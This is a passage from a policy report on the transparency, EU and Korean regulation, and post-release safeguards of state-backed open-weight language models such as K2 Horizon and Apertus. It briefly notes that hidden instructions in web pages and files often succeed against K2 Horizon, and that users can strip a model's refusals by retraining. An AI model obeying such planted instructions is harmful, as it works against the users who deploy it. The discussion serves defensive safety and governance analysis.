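Even on Stanford's index, a developer could score 89 out of 100 without publishing anything about its model's risks. Five indicators cover risks, five cover the measures a developer takes against them, and one covers risk thresholds, so a developer that skips them all loses 11 points. One of these indicators is about protecting the weights from theft, which matters little once anyone can download them.

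The index also gives credit for disclosure, whatever the results show. A developer earns the point for publishing terrible safety scores, but not if it never ran the tests. This is sensible for a transparency index because marking down bad results would encourage developers to hide them, but it means that buyers still have to read the results.

A model can be very open and still have incomplete safety reporting. K2 Think V2 ranks joint first for openness, but its "Critical" risk rating is unexplained. Safety reporting is also limited outside national programmes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

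### What IFM released with K2 Horizon

The release inventory in *K2-Horizon* is the longest for any model discussed here. It covers all six sizes.

| What IFM released | Amount | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 380, from 36 to 70 per model | See when an ability or a fault appeared |
| Training logs | 58 runs | Check that training went as described |
| Pretraining data | 21.6 TB | Search for test questions, errors and bias |
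| Code | 17 repositories | Repeat or change a step of the process |
| Quantised builds | 23 | Run the models on smaller machines |

(A quantised build stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, sometimes at a cost in accuracy.)

The K2 Team's study of its own checkpoints is an example of the analysis such a release makes possible. The largest model's final pass rate on Terminal-Bench is nearly double the 37.8 percent it reached at the end of mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training. In 12.9 percent of the trials at that point, the agent got stuck repeatedly trying to interrupt the terminal. Reinforcement learning barely changed that share, but the final round of supervised fine-tuning reduced it to below 1 percent.

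The team then looked for the cause in the training data. It found 446 turns in the last mid-training stage where the terminal had stalled, and the agent didn't simply wait in any of them. In the examples used for the final round, the agent waited 70.1 percent of the time. Outsiders with only the weights could have seen that the model waits, but they couldn't have found out why.

However, the 21.6 TB of files that IFM released contains only pretraining data. The later stages used about 1.17 trillion tokens of documents and agent records from IFM's pipelines and public collections. For these stages, the inventory includes code for regenerating the data. Running that code won't reproduce the same files, because language models wrote much of the text by random sampling and some pipelines use a commercial web search service whose results change.

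The missing files matter because those later stages account for much of the Terminal-Bench score. Outsiders checking whether the model saw a test task shortly before release can search only a reconstruction of the data. In this respect, the release is less open than that of IFM's previous model, *K2-V2*, which included the mid-training and fine-tuning datasets, TxT360-Midas and TxT360-3efforts. The K2 Horizon inventory gives no reason for the change.

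### Did IFM keep its September promises?

By its own November inventory, IFM has since supplied most of the files that were missing from K2 Horizon's "fully open" launch.

| Model | What IFM's download page offered in September | What the November inventory lists |
|---|---|---|
| 375B | Final weights; earlier checkpoints, data and training code promised | 68 checkpoints, logs of 8 runs, pretraining data and code |
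| 32B | An unfinished "Stage 1" model; final version promised | Final weights, 69 checkpoints, logs of 7 runs, the same data and code |
| 7B | Weights, with the other files described as already public | 70 checkpoints, logs of 14 runs, the same data and code |

The later-stage data is the exception. The inventory lists only the pipelines for that stage, although IFM promised "the data" without qualification and the September page for the largest model had a link labelled "Midtraining Data".

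The 32B model changed the most. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 36.6 on IFM's September page, *K2-Horizon-32B-FP8*, to 62.6 in November. IFM labelled the early version clearly but told users on that page to load "K2-Horizon-32B" from the default branch, which would presumably have given them a different model after the update. A ministry that tested the model in September could easily have installed a version in November that it had never tested.

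A developer can publish early and still call the project open, as long as it lists what is missing and gives a release date for each item. IFM listed the missing items but gave no dates on these pages.

### Apertus and A.X K2

The Swiss developers of Apertus published the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code and evaluation code. For the data, they released the scripts that rebuild the training set from openly available sources. The training set excludes pages from websites that now refuse AI crawlers, even pages crawled before the refusal.

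Apertus is almost as open as K2 Horizon for someone with enough storage and time, because the Swiss team provides a recipe for rebuilding its web text. Rebuilding the text is harder than downloading it, and the result may differ if a source has disappeared. But IFM also relies on a recipe, for text that language models generated, and that text is much harder to recover exactly than web text from a fixed archive.

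SK Telecom's A.X K2 is a more typical release. The company provides downloadable weights and a detailed report, but no access to its crawl of the Korean web. Outsiders can therefore rerun the tests but can't search the Korean data for test questions. A.X K2 best fits the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework. K2 Horizon would reach the highest if the assessors accepted pipelines in place of the later-stage data.

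### What to publish, and what each item is for

The next table is based on the checks that outsiders need to make. Items marked "No" come from problems with the models discussed so far, not from an existing standard.

| Item | Check it permits | In an existing standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Test code, prompts and exact settings | Repeating a score | Yes: Transparency Index, Model Openness Framework (Class II) |
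| Number of attempts and any helper models | Telling a single answer from the best of several | Not as a separate item |
| Result for each question, with the raw answer where that is safe | Marking the answers again; comparing models question by question | No, though the Model Openness Framework has sample outputs as an optional item |
| Overlap between training and test data | Finding scores that memory may have raised | Yes: Transparency Index |
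| Version and settings of every rival model | Judging whether a comparison is fair | No |
| Base model, and any models that wrote training data | Tracing origin and inherited faults | Yes: Transparency Index |
| Safety results by category, with the number of cases | Finding weaknesses that an average hides | Partly: Transparency Index asks for risk evaluations |
| Capability tests with refusals removed | Estimating the harm a modified copy could do | No |
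| Known failures | Deciding where not to use the model | Partly: Transparency Index covers limitations under risks |
| Contact for reports | Telling the developer about a flaw | Yes: Transparency Index |
| Record of changes | Knowing whether two scores describe the same model | Yes: Transparency Index |

A standard can include an item that hardly any developers supply. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argued for this disclosure, but a year later Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap. IFM published a search of its pretraining data, which puts it ahead of every company in Stanford's index on this item.

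#### Exact settings

The way *K2-Horizon* reports its test settings is a good model for other developers. For each of the small models' AIME contests, it states the number of samples per problem (32), the maximum answer length and the program that marked the answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, the K2 Team used one sample on each of the 2,158 text-only questions. The full exam has about 2,500 questions, so another developer's score could cover several hundred more.

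The K2 Team is less thorough about the rival models. On BrowseComp, it ran its own model with one method for managing long searches but took the rivals' scores from their developers' reports, and each developer used its own software. The team discloses this, as it should, but a small note beside each rival's score would make readers less likely to mistake the row for a controlled comparison.

A one-line note saying how many attempts the model made at each question would have prevented much of the confusion over the first K2 Think, whose scores came from the best of three answers.

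#### A result for every question

Averages leave out information that readers need to compare two models. Suppose two models attempt the same $n$ safety tasks. Model A alone behaves safely on $a$ of them, and model B alone on $b$. The difference between their scores is $(b-a)/n$, and its standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(b-a)^2}{n}}$$

Readers can calculate $b-a$ from the averages but not $a+b$, the number of tasks on which the models disagree. In IFM's agent tests, K2 Horizon gave no usable harmful help on 148 of 254 malicious tasks, and Kimi K3 on 166. If the models disagreed on 40 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 2.4 percentage points, so Kimi K3's lead of 7.1 points would be about three times the standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

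If the models' failures were independent, they would disagree on about 120 tasks, and the standard error of the difference in their scores would be 4.3 points. Luck could then reasonably explain the difference. IFM already has the result for each task, so it could settle the question by publishing all 254.

Releasing the raw answers as well would let outsiders mark them again with a different judge. The answers also take little space. If each of the 16,458 answers in IFM's chat safety tests took 20 kilobytes, they would total about 330 megabytes, a tiny addition to 21.6 TB. IFM's inventory lists evaluation code but no answers.

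#### Models that wrote the training data

When other models wrote much of the training text, a release should name them as well as the base model. K2 Horizon has no foreign base model, but the K2 Team relied mainly on two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write tasks and worked examples for supervised fine-tuning. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 also produced 2.3 million agent records for mid-training. Outsiders depend on the developer to report this, because comparing weights does not reveal it.

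K2 Horizon and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have almost the same score on IFM's malicious agent tasks. K2 Horizon may have learned unsafe behaviour from its teacher, or the same tasks may simply be hard for both models. With a verdict for each task, researchers could check whether K2 Horizon's failures match its teachers' more closely than GLM-5.2's, which the team doesn't name as a main teacher for fine-tuning.

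#### Numbers behind the safety categories

Categories are useful only if readers know how many cases each one contains. K2 Horizon refused 23.1 percent of direct requests to run malicious code. The K2 Team warns that the task groups behind such figures are small but doesn't print this group's size beside the result. Readers can work out from the other percentages in the coding group that there were 13 requests, of which the model refused three.

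With three refusals out of 13, the 95 percent confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from about 8 to 50 percent. The result is still bad, but it gives almost no basis for saying whether the next version has improved.

Quantised builds also need their own results, because many users will run them. The most compressed 7B build that IFM tested loses 2.1 points on average across seven benchmarks, and the corresponding 3.7B build loses 6.9. IFM reports these losses but breaks its safety results down only by model size. Compression could weaken refusals as well as accuracy, which would matter to a hospital or ministry running a compressed build on one small server.

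#### Known failures

The best item of this kind in *K2-Horizon* is a mistake the team admits to. All 2.3 million agent records from Qwen3.5 had the code in a folder called "/workspace", so the model learned to expect that folder. When a test's code was in a different folder and the location wasn't given, the agent used twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40 percent. The team varied the folder in later training.

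No benchmark average would have revealed this failure, and a government department could have spent weeks looking for the fault in its own set-up. Publishing such failures also saves other developers from repeating them.

#### Changes and contacts

Version records would explain score differences that otherwise look suspicious. In September, IFM listed a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 39.1 for the 7B model. The November report lists 44.6, which the K2 Team attributes to a later checkpoint. But 39.1 also appears in that report's comparison of file formats, where the team limited the model to about 65,000 tokens of context. The run that scored 44.6 allowed 256,000. Readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the new weights and how much from the longer context.

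IFM gives its checkpoints permanent tags and advises users to name one when they need repeatable results. It could also put the tag beside every score and add a short list of what changed between checkpoints.

The September pages for the 375B, 32B and 7B models give no address for safety reports. The technical report lists two researchers' email addresses for correspondence, but these may stop working if the researchers change jobs. A shared address with a stated response time would be better. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, but it can warn their users and fix the next version.

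### Can small teams afford this?

Most of the list takes little effort to release, because the developer already has the information. Anyone who ran a test knows the settings, the number of attempts and the versions of the models involved, and has the results for each question on file.

Storage also costs less than one might expect. If every K2 Horizon checkpoint is as large as the final weights, the 380 checkpoints take up about 64 TB, three times as much as the pretraining data. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, the checkpoints and data together would cost about $1,700 a month before download charges. A smaller team could keep only the checkpoint from the end of each training stage. For a model like the largest K2 Horizon, that would cut checkpoint storage by about 90%.

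Stanford's results also suggest that money isn't the main obstacle. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78 points. A group that included Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta averaged 36. Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than any of those four, and AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 to 66 in two years.

The objection is stronger when it concerns staff time. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared their own reports and spent more time with the index team, and a university group may have nobody to spare. Preparing a clean dataset or testing a model with its refusals removed can take specialists weeks. Governments could fund this work in the original grant, since it would be unreasonable to demand it from a team whose budget has run out.

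If a team can do only a little, I would start with the test settings, the base and teacher models, the safety results by category, a contact address and a list of changes. Preparing these would probably take only days, and they would have prevented or shortened several of the disputes over K2 Think and the Korean models.

### What if the training data is copyrighted?

Copyright is a serious obstacle to releasing data. IFM offers its web dataset under a licence that permits reuse with attribution, but the licence can't grant rights that belong to the people who wrote the pages. A Korean company that published its full crawl might face lawsuits from the country's newspapers.

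Developers have other ways to let outsiders check the data. If the sources are public, they can publish scripts, as the Apertus team did. The Open Source Initiative's definition accepts a detailed description of data that the developer can't share. Stanford's index gives a point for letting a third party access the data directly, which a developer could do by admitting a university or testing institute under a confidentiality agreement.

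A search service would be enough for the most common check. SK Telecom could let researchers submit test questions and see how many matches there are in its Korean crawl, without showing them the text. The service would miss translations and paraphrases, as IFM's own search does, and researchers would have to trust that the company was searching the whole crawl. It would still be much better than no access.

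Copyright is also a poor excuse for withholding the rest of the list. It doesn't stop a developer from naming its teacher models or reporting the size of a safety test. (European law separately requires many developers to publish a summary of their training data.)

### Could safety results help attackers?

Publishing how often a model fails security tests mostly helps defenders, though it could also help attackers a little. The K2 Horizon report, for example, shows that hidden instructions in web pages and files often succeed against the model. An attacker can discover this without the report by downloading the weights and testing them for an afternoon, with unlimited attempts and no risk that the developer will notice. A small public office is much less likely to run such tests before it connects the model to its email.

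A developer shouldn't publish material that an attacker couldn't easily produce, such as working exploits against real systems, dangerous instructions from a weapons test, or a ready-made copy of the model that never refuses. It can still publish an outline of the method, the number of tasks and the overall result, and give the details to a government institute. For the statistical comparison above, outsiders need only a verdict for each task, not the harmful answer.

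Deciding whether to publish results is hardest for tests run with the model's refusals removed, because a high score could attract criminals to the model. A developer that fears this before release has reason to reconsider while it can still keep the weights private. If the score is no higher than that of a model anyone can already download, publishing it helps attackers very little.

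## Which rules apply when the developer is backed by a state?

Where binding rules exist, they apply to state-backed developers much as they do to private companies. The European Union's AI Act covers public bodies and foreign developers, although an open licence removes most of the paperwork. South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes its frontier safety duties only on models far larger than any in the national contest. The United Arab Emirates and Switzerland appear to have no binding law aimed at general-purpose models. Another problem is that the government enforcing the rules may also have paid for the model.

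### Does the AI Act cover public institutes?

The Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. A provider can be a company, a public authority or any other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and makes it available in the EU under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a first upload to a public download site as making a model available in the EU, wherever the developer is based. On this reading, IFM and SK Telecom became providers when they put their weights online for Europeans to download.

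A university could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it released purely for research, because the Act applies only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". That can include giving models away, and the guidelines don't settle where commercial activity begins. However, when the Commission chose its compute threshold for general-purpose models, it set aside several academic and non-profit research models as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. IFM would find this hard to argue because it intends its largest K2 Horizon model for businesses, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

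A government can itself be the provider. If a body commissions a model and releases it under its own name, that body has the provider's duties. The Ukrainian state would be the provider if Kyivstar hands over the national model as planned and the state then releases it in the EU. For a consortium, such as the five Portuguese universities behind Amália, the provider is usually the coordinator.

### What an open licence removes

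The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the duties and exemptions summarised here.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
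| A copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, model evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Apache 2.0, which IFM, SK Telecom and LG AI Research use for their latest models, has no such limits. Upstage's own licence allows commercial use, but whether it qualifies depends on its other terms.

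A developer also loses the exemption by charging for the model or by offering it only on a website that shows paid advertisements. It may still sell optional services, so SK Telecom can sell support for A.X K2 as long as the weights stay free.

The copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory because a developer can release an open model while disclosing little about its training data. Outsiders would learn more from a summary for A.X K2, whose Korean web data is private, than from one for K2 Horizon, whose pretraining data anyone can download.

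Publishing the data doesn't replace the summary, though, because the Commission has a template for it. IFM's release inventory in *K2-Horizon* lists neither a summary nor a copyright policy, although IFM may have published them elsewhere. The Swiss team published a summary for Apertus alongside its weights, so a public institute can do the work. Many developers were late. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin counted 39 public summaries in early August 2026 and believed another 20 were missing.

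The exemption covers only the model. A government office that uses K2 Horizon to help decide who receives benefits may still be running a high-risk AI system. The rules for most high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027, and they apply even if the underlying model is open.

### How close are national models to the EU's threshold?

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train it. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly

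$$C = 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The European Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and defines $P$ as the total. For a mixture-of-experts model, $P$ should be the number of active parameters, because the others do no work on that token. The choice matters a great deal for the largest K2 Horizon. Its 23.6 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens give

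$$6 \times (23.6 \times 10^9) \times (17 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{24}$$

which is about a quarter of the threshold. Using all 379 billion parameters would give $3.9 \times 10^{25}$, almost four times the threshold, and would wrongly place the model under the heavier duties.

The next table applies the formula to several national models, using the developers' published sizes and token counts.

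| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B | 23.6B | 17.0T | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 24% |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 32.2B | 22T, pretraining only | $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 43% |
| K2 Horizon 36B | 4.7B | 22T, pretraining only | $6.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 6% |
| K2 Horizon 0.9B | 0.9B | 5.6T | $3.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.3% |
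| A.X K2 | 33B | 8.2T | $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 16% |
| Apertus 70B | 70B | 15T | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 63% |

All six fall below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so small omissions don't matter. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, adds about 2 percent to the total for the largest K2 Horizon model. The developer may have no provider duties for the 0.9B model, because the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose only above $10^{23}$ operations.

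#### Does synthetic data count?

When checking a model against the systemic-risk threshold, a developer must include the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even text it later discarded, but can leave out the computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data.

IFM has released its pretraining data, including the roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, so the compute used to generate them doesn't count towards the threshold. Counting it would probably not change the result. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. To bring the largest K2 Horizon over the threshold, the models that generated the synthetic tokens would have needed an average of about 380 billion active parameters, 16 times as many as K2 Horizon uses. This estimate leaves out discarded text and the compute used to read source documents.

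IFM hasn't released the 1.17 trillion tokens used in later stages, so the compute used to generate any private synthetic text among them counts. If models with 50 billion active parameters wrote all 1.17 trillion tokens and IFM discarded nine drafts out of ten, that would add about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and the model would still be well below the threshold.

Under the rule for synthetic data, a developer slightly above the threshold could get below it by publishing its synthetic data, which would make the model more transparent but no less capable.

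#### Is compute a good measure of risk?

The K2 Horizon family suggests that compute is a poor proxy for capability. The 32B model used almost twice as much compute as the 375B flagship. The 36B model used about a seventh as much as the 32B and, according to *K2-Horizon*, matches it or comes within a few points on every benchmark.

Developers can also leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, such as Kimi K3 for K2 Horizon. A model taught by stronger ones can therefore be more capable than its own compute suggests.

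The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy, and it can designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It is unlikely to do this for K2 Horizon, which trails the leading closed models. The provider of a model above the threshold can challenge the presumption by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards. This is sensible for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards.

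### Who is responsible after retraining?

Someone who retrains another developer's model becomes its provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations for an ordinary model, or a third of $10^{25}$ for one with systemic risk. The new provider has to document only its own changes, unless the original model has systemic risk.

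The first K2 Think shows a weakness in the compute test, which will tend to miss reasoning training because such training can change what a model does while using little compute. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so IFM would have needed the equivalent of about 6 trillion more to pass the one-third mark. Its supervised examples and 92,000 reinforcement-learning problems required far less. IFM therefore probably had no provider duties for K2 Think, even though it presented the model as matching rivals many times its size, which would surely count as a significant change in capabilities. Alibaba has until August 2027 to comply for Qwen2.5 because it released the model before the rules took effect.

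IFM's legal position changed when it moved to its own base model. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after pretraining as part of the same model, so IFM is responsible for K2-V2 and K2 Think V2 together. LG AI Research and Upstage built K-EXAONE 2.0 and Solar Open 2 on their own earlier models, so they would have to include the compute used for the older weights when checking the newer models against the threshold.

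### What can the Commission do?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, test their models, order them to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or recall it. It can also fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million, so the maximum fine for a small public institute would be €15 million.

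The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, soon sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies that had not published data summaries or taken part in informal talks had to explain how they were complying. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, but the Commission has not published a list, so it is not publicly known whether any national programme received a request.

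The Commission would have trouble enforcing the Act against a developer like IFM. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. The open-source exemption also means that IFM doesn't need a representative in the EU, and collecting a fine from an Abu Dhabi institute with no European assets could be difficult. A warning might still work, because IFM wants researchers and businesses to adopt its models, and European public offices would hesitate to use one that the AI Office had found in breach.

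### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, sets rules for generative, high-impact and high-performance AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The rules for generative AI concern transparency. The high-impact rules apply to AI used in sensitive fields and include human oversight and a plan to protect users. A company offering a contest model for such work could face these duties whatever the model's size, but the Act gives little detail on which company in the supply chain must meet each one, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

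The high-performance rules are the closest equivalent to the EU's systemic-risk duties. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), they start at $10^{26}$ operations of compute, ten times the EU threshold, and may require a risk-management plan and user protection throughout the system's life. They cover a system only if it also uses cutting-edge technology and poses a risk of significant effects on safety and fundamental rights (DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*).

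A.X K2 used $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about a sixtieth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. LG has not published a comparable estimate for K-EXAONE 2.0. With 37 billion active parameters, that model would need about 450 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, over 20 times as many as K2 Horizon's 32B model used. Solar Open 2 would need even more tokens because it has fewer active parameters.

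The government's processors couldn't take a contest team over the threshold either. The Commission's other method of estimating compute works from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

$N$ is the number of processors, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of each processor and $U$ the share of that speed achieved. Each team in the third round gets about 1,000 B200s, each of which can do about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. Running them all at full speed for six months would give $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or about twice that with less precise arithmetic. Both figures are below the Korean threshold. To reach it, a team would need to add its own processors or carry over a great deal of compute from earlier models.

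The same team could, however, exceed the European threshold. Six months of continuous training at a more realistic 25 to 40 percent of peak speed would use between $0.9$ and $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The real figure will probably be lower because teams spend part of that time on experiments, but they should estimate it before training. The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

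Before the law took effect, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticised the Korean threshold in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), which calls compute thresholds a blunt tool and prefers oversight based on performance. The results for K2 Horizon's 32B and 36B models support this criticism. However, a performance test would need regular updates, and a developer can estimate compute before training begins.

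### Places without a binding model law

The UAE has published principles for responsible AI but does not appear to have a binding law on general-purpose models. When MBZUAI published K2 Think V2 with a "Critical" risk rating, for example, no UAE law on AI models appears to have required it to explain the rating or delay the release. The federal data protection law covers some uses of personal data but excludes government bodies. IFM's main legal duties as a model developer may therefore come from EU law.

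Switzerland has no AI statute. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and asked officials to prepare draft legislation by the end of 2026. General laws on data protection and copyright still apply to Apertus, and the EU's rules apply because people in the EU can download it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act are both aimed at models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Every model in the table used less than a tenth of that, so these laws would not apply to IFM or the Swiss universities even if they covered foreign public institutes. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 also exempted accredited universities engaged in academic research.

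### The state as sponsor, customer and regulator

South Korea's science ministry chose the contest teams, gave them processors and scored their models. Under the AI Basic Act, the same ministry can inspect AI companies and order them to suspend or correct a service. The Act both promotes the industry and imposes basic safety duties, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

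This conflict is limited for the current contest models because the high-performance rules don't apply to them. It will be much more serious for the new frontier project. Even if the 10,000 processors in its draft budget were no faster than B200s, they could reach the compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in a little over four months at 40 percent of peak speed. One of the first Korean models to meet the threshold may therefore be partly owned by the government, and the ministry that sponsored it would have to decide whether to order changes.

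The European Commission has a similar conflict because it alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, including ones it helped to pay for. It promotes European open models and helps to fund the supercomputers that train them, as its *Europe’s Open-Source AI Landscape* describes. The Latvian company Tilde used 2 million processor-hours on one of these supercomputers to train TildeOpen, an open language model with 30 billion parameters. TildeOpen almost certainly counts as a general-purpose model, because an example in the Commission's guidelines equates a tenth as many hours on Nvidia's A100 processors with about $10^{23}$ operations.

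Governments can also shape the market for a model they fund. In September 2026, the Dutch research organisation TNO published *Open and European language models*, which sets out criteria to help Dutch public bodies choose such models. The criteria give weight to European ownership, data and languages. These are reasonable things for a government to consider, but TNO is also one of the developers of GPT-NL, a publicly funded Dutch language model that would do well on them. There is no sign that TNO wrote the criteria to favour its own model, but having another body write them would have removed the doubt.

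#### The case for separate bodies

A ministry that has presented a model as a national achievement will be embarrassed if its own tests find the model unsafe. Even without being dishonest, it may therefore choose easier tests, delay publication or give the developer more time than it would give a foreign company. The Korean ministry's delay in publishing its detailed contest scores may be a mild example.

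Governments have faced the same conflict of interest in nuclear power. In 1975, the United States replaced its Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and licensed reactors, with separate bodies for the two jobs. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until 2012, when it set up a separate regulator following the Fukushima accident the year before. Officials are under similar pressure when they have to judge a language model project they helped to start.

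The EU has one real separation of this kind. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, oversees how the EU's own institutions comply with the AI Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission therefore does not investigate its own use of AI systems, but it is still responsible for judging general-purpose models that it has helped to fund.

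#### The case for using the sponsor's leverage

A sponsor often has more influence over a developer than a regulator does, because a team that could easily pay a fine would still take the threat of losing its processors very seriously. The maximum fine under Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won (about $20,000), while six months of processors for one contest team cost more than 1,300 times as much.

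A state sponsor knows about a model earlier than a regulator does. It can ask for training logs, require safety tests before release and withhold the next payment until the developer has run them. A regulator that gets involved after the weights are public has far fewer options. In countries without a law on AI models, a funding contract may be the only way to impose safety requirements.

The Korean contest shows that this leverage works, though the ministry has not used it much for safety. The ministry removed Naver Cloud within weeks of the dispute over borrowed weights, a much faster and heavier penalty than most regulators could impose.

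A government could combine the two approaches. The sponsor would write safety tests into the funding contract, and a body that doesn't answer to the sponsoring ministry would run them and publish the results. The sponsor could stop funding a developer that failed, but couldn't change the results. Korea's AI Safety Institute could do the testing if it reported on contest models to parliament or to another ministry.

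A small country may not have enough specialists for two bodies, but it doesn't need to duplicate them, because what matters is who can suppress or alter a result. It could also ask another country's institute to run the tests, since foreign testers have less reason to protect the model's reputation. But they might want to make a competitor look bad, so they should publish their methods and let the developer reply.

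## What can anyone control once the weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, see how people use them or stop anyone from retraining them. The strongest safeguards therefore come before release, and later ones depend mostly on companies that host or adapt the model. Most national models add little to what attackers can already download. That could change if Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open models, start withholding them.

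### What changes at release

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can switch it off. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control order on 12 June that required it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time.

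IFM could not do the same with K2 Horizon. It could delete the files from its download page, but existing copies would keep working, and anyone who has one could upload it elsewhere. Supporters of open release accept this. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, acknowledges that the original developer cannot control weights once they are published.

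The developer also loses its filters and its ability to see what users do. For Fable 5, Anthropic combined several safeguards with monitoring and kept user data for 30 days to help detect abuse, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. None of this is in the weights, so people who run a model on their own hardware can leave out the filters. Just Security (2024) points out that the developer can't monitor them either.

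When a developer trains a model to refuse some requests, the released weights include the effects of that training. But later training can weaken the refusals, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says users can remove them with minimal effort. The refusal scores developers publish therefore describe only the unmodified model.

Many users never deal with the developer. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, studied download records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They describe a growing number of intermediaries who compress, repackage and adapt models for others. A hospital could end up with a version of K2 Horizon that two such groups had changed, without knowing what either did.

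### Safeguards before release

#### Filtering the training data

Safety training teaches a model not to use some of what it has learned. Filtering the pretraining data instead removes hazardous documents, such as detailed material on biological weapons, so the model never learns from them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards. Filtering did not visibly damage unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool.

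These models were about one-fiftieth the size of the largest K2 Horizon, and a bigger model might infer more of the missing material from related facts. Filtering is also better suited to biology than to hacking, because a model that can find and fix bugs has already learned much of what it needs to exploit them. Coding is one of K2 Horizon's strengths.

IFM could filter dangerous documents out of its data because it does its own pretraining and already deletes documents that contain test questions. Portugal and Ukraine start from other developers' models, so they depend on what those developers removed. If a fully open project lists the deleted documents so that outsiders can check the filter, it also gives everyone an index of the most dangerous ones. It could instead publish the filter's rules and totals, and show the list only to a government institute.

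#### Testing a retrained version

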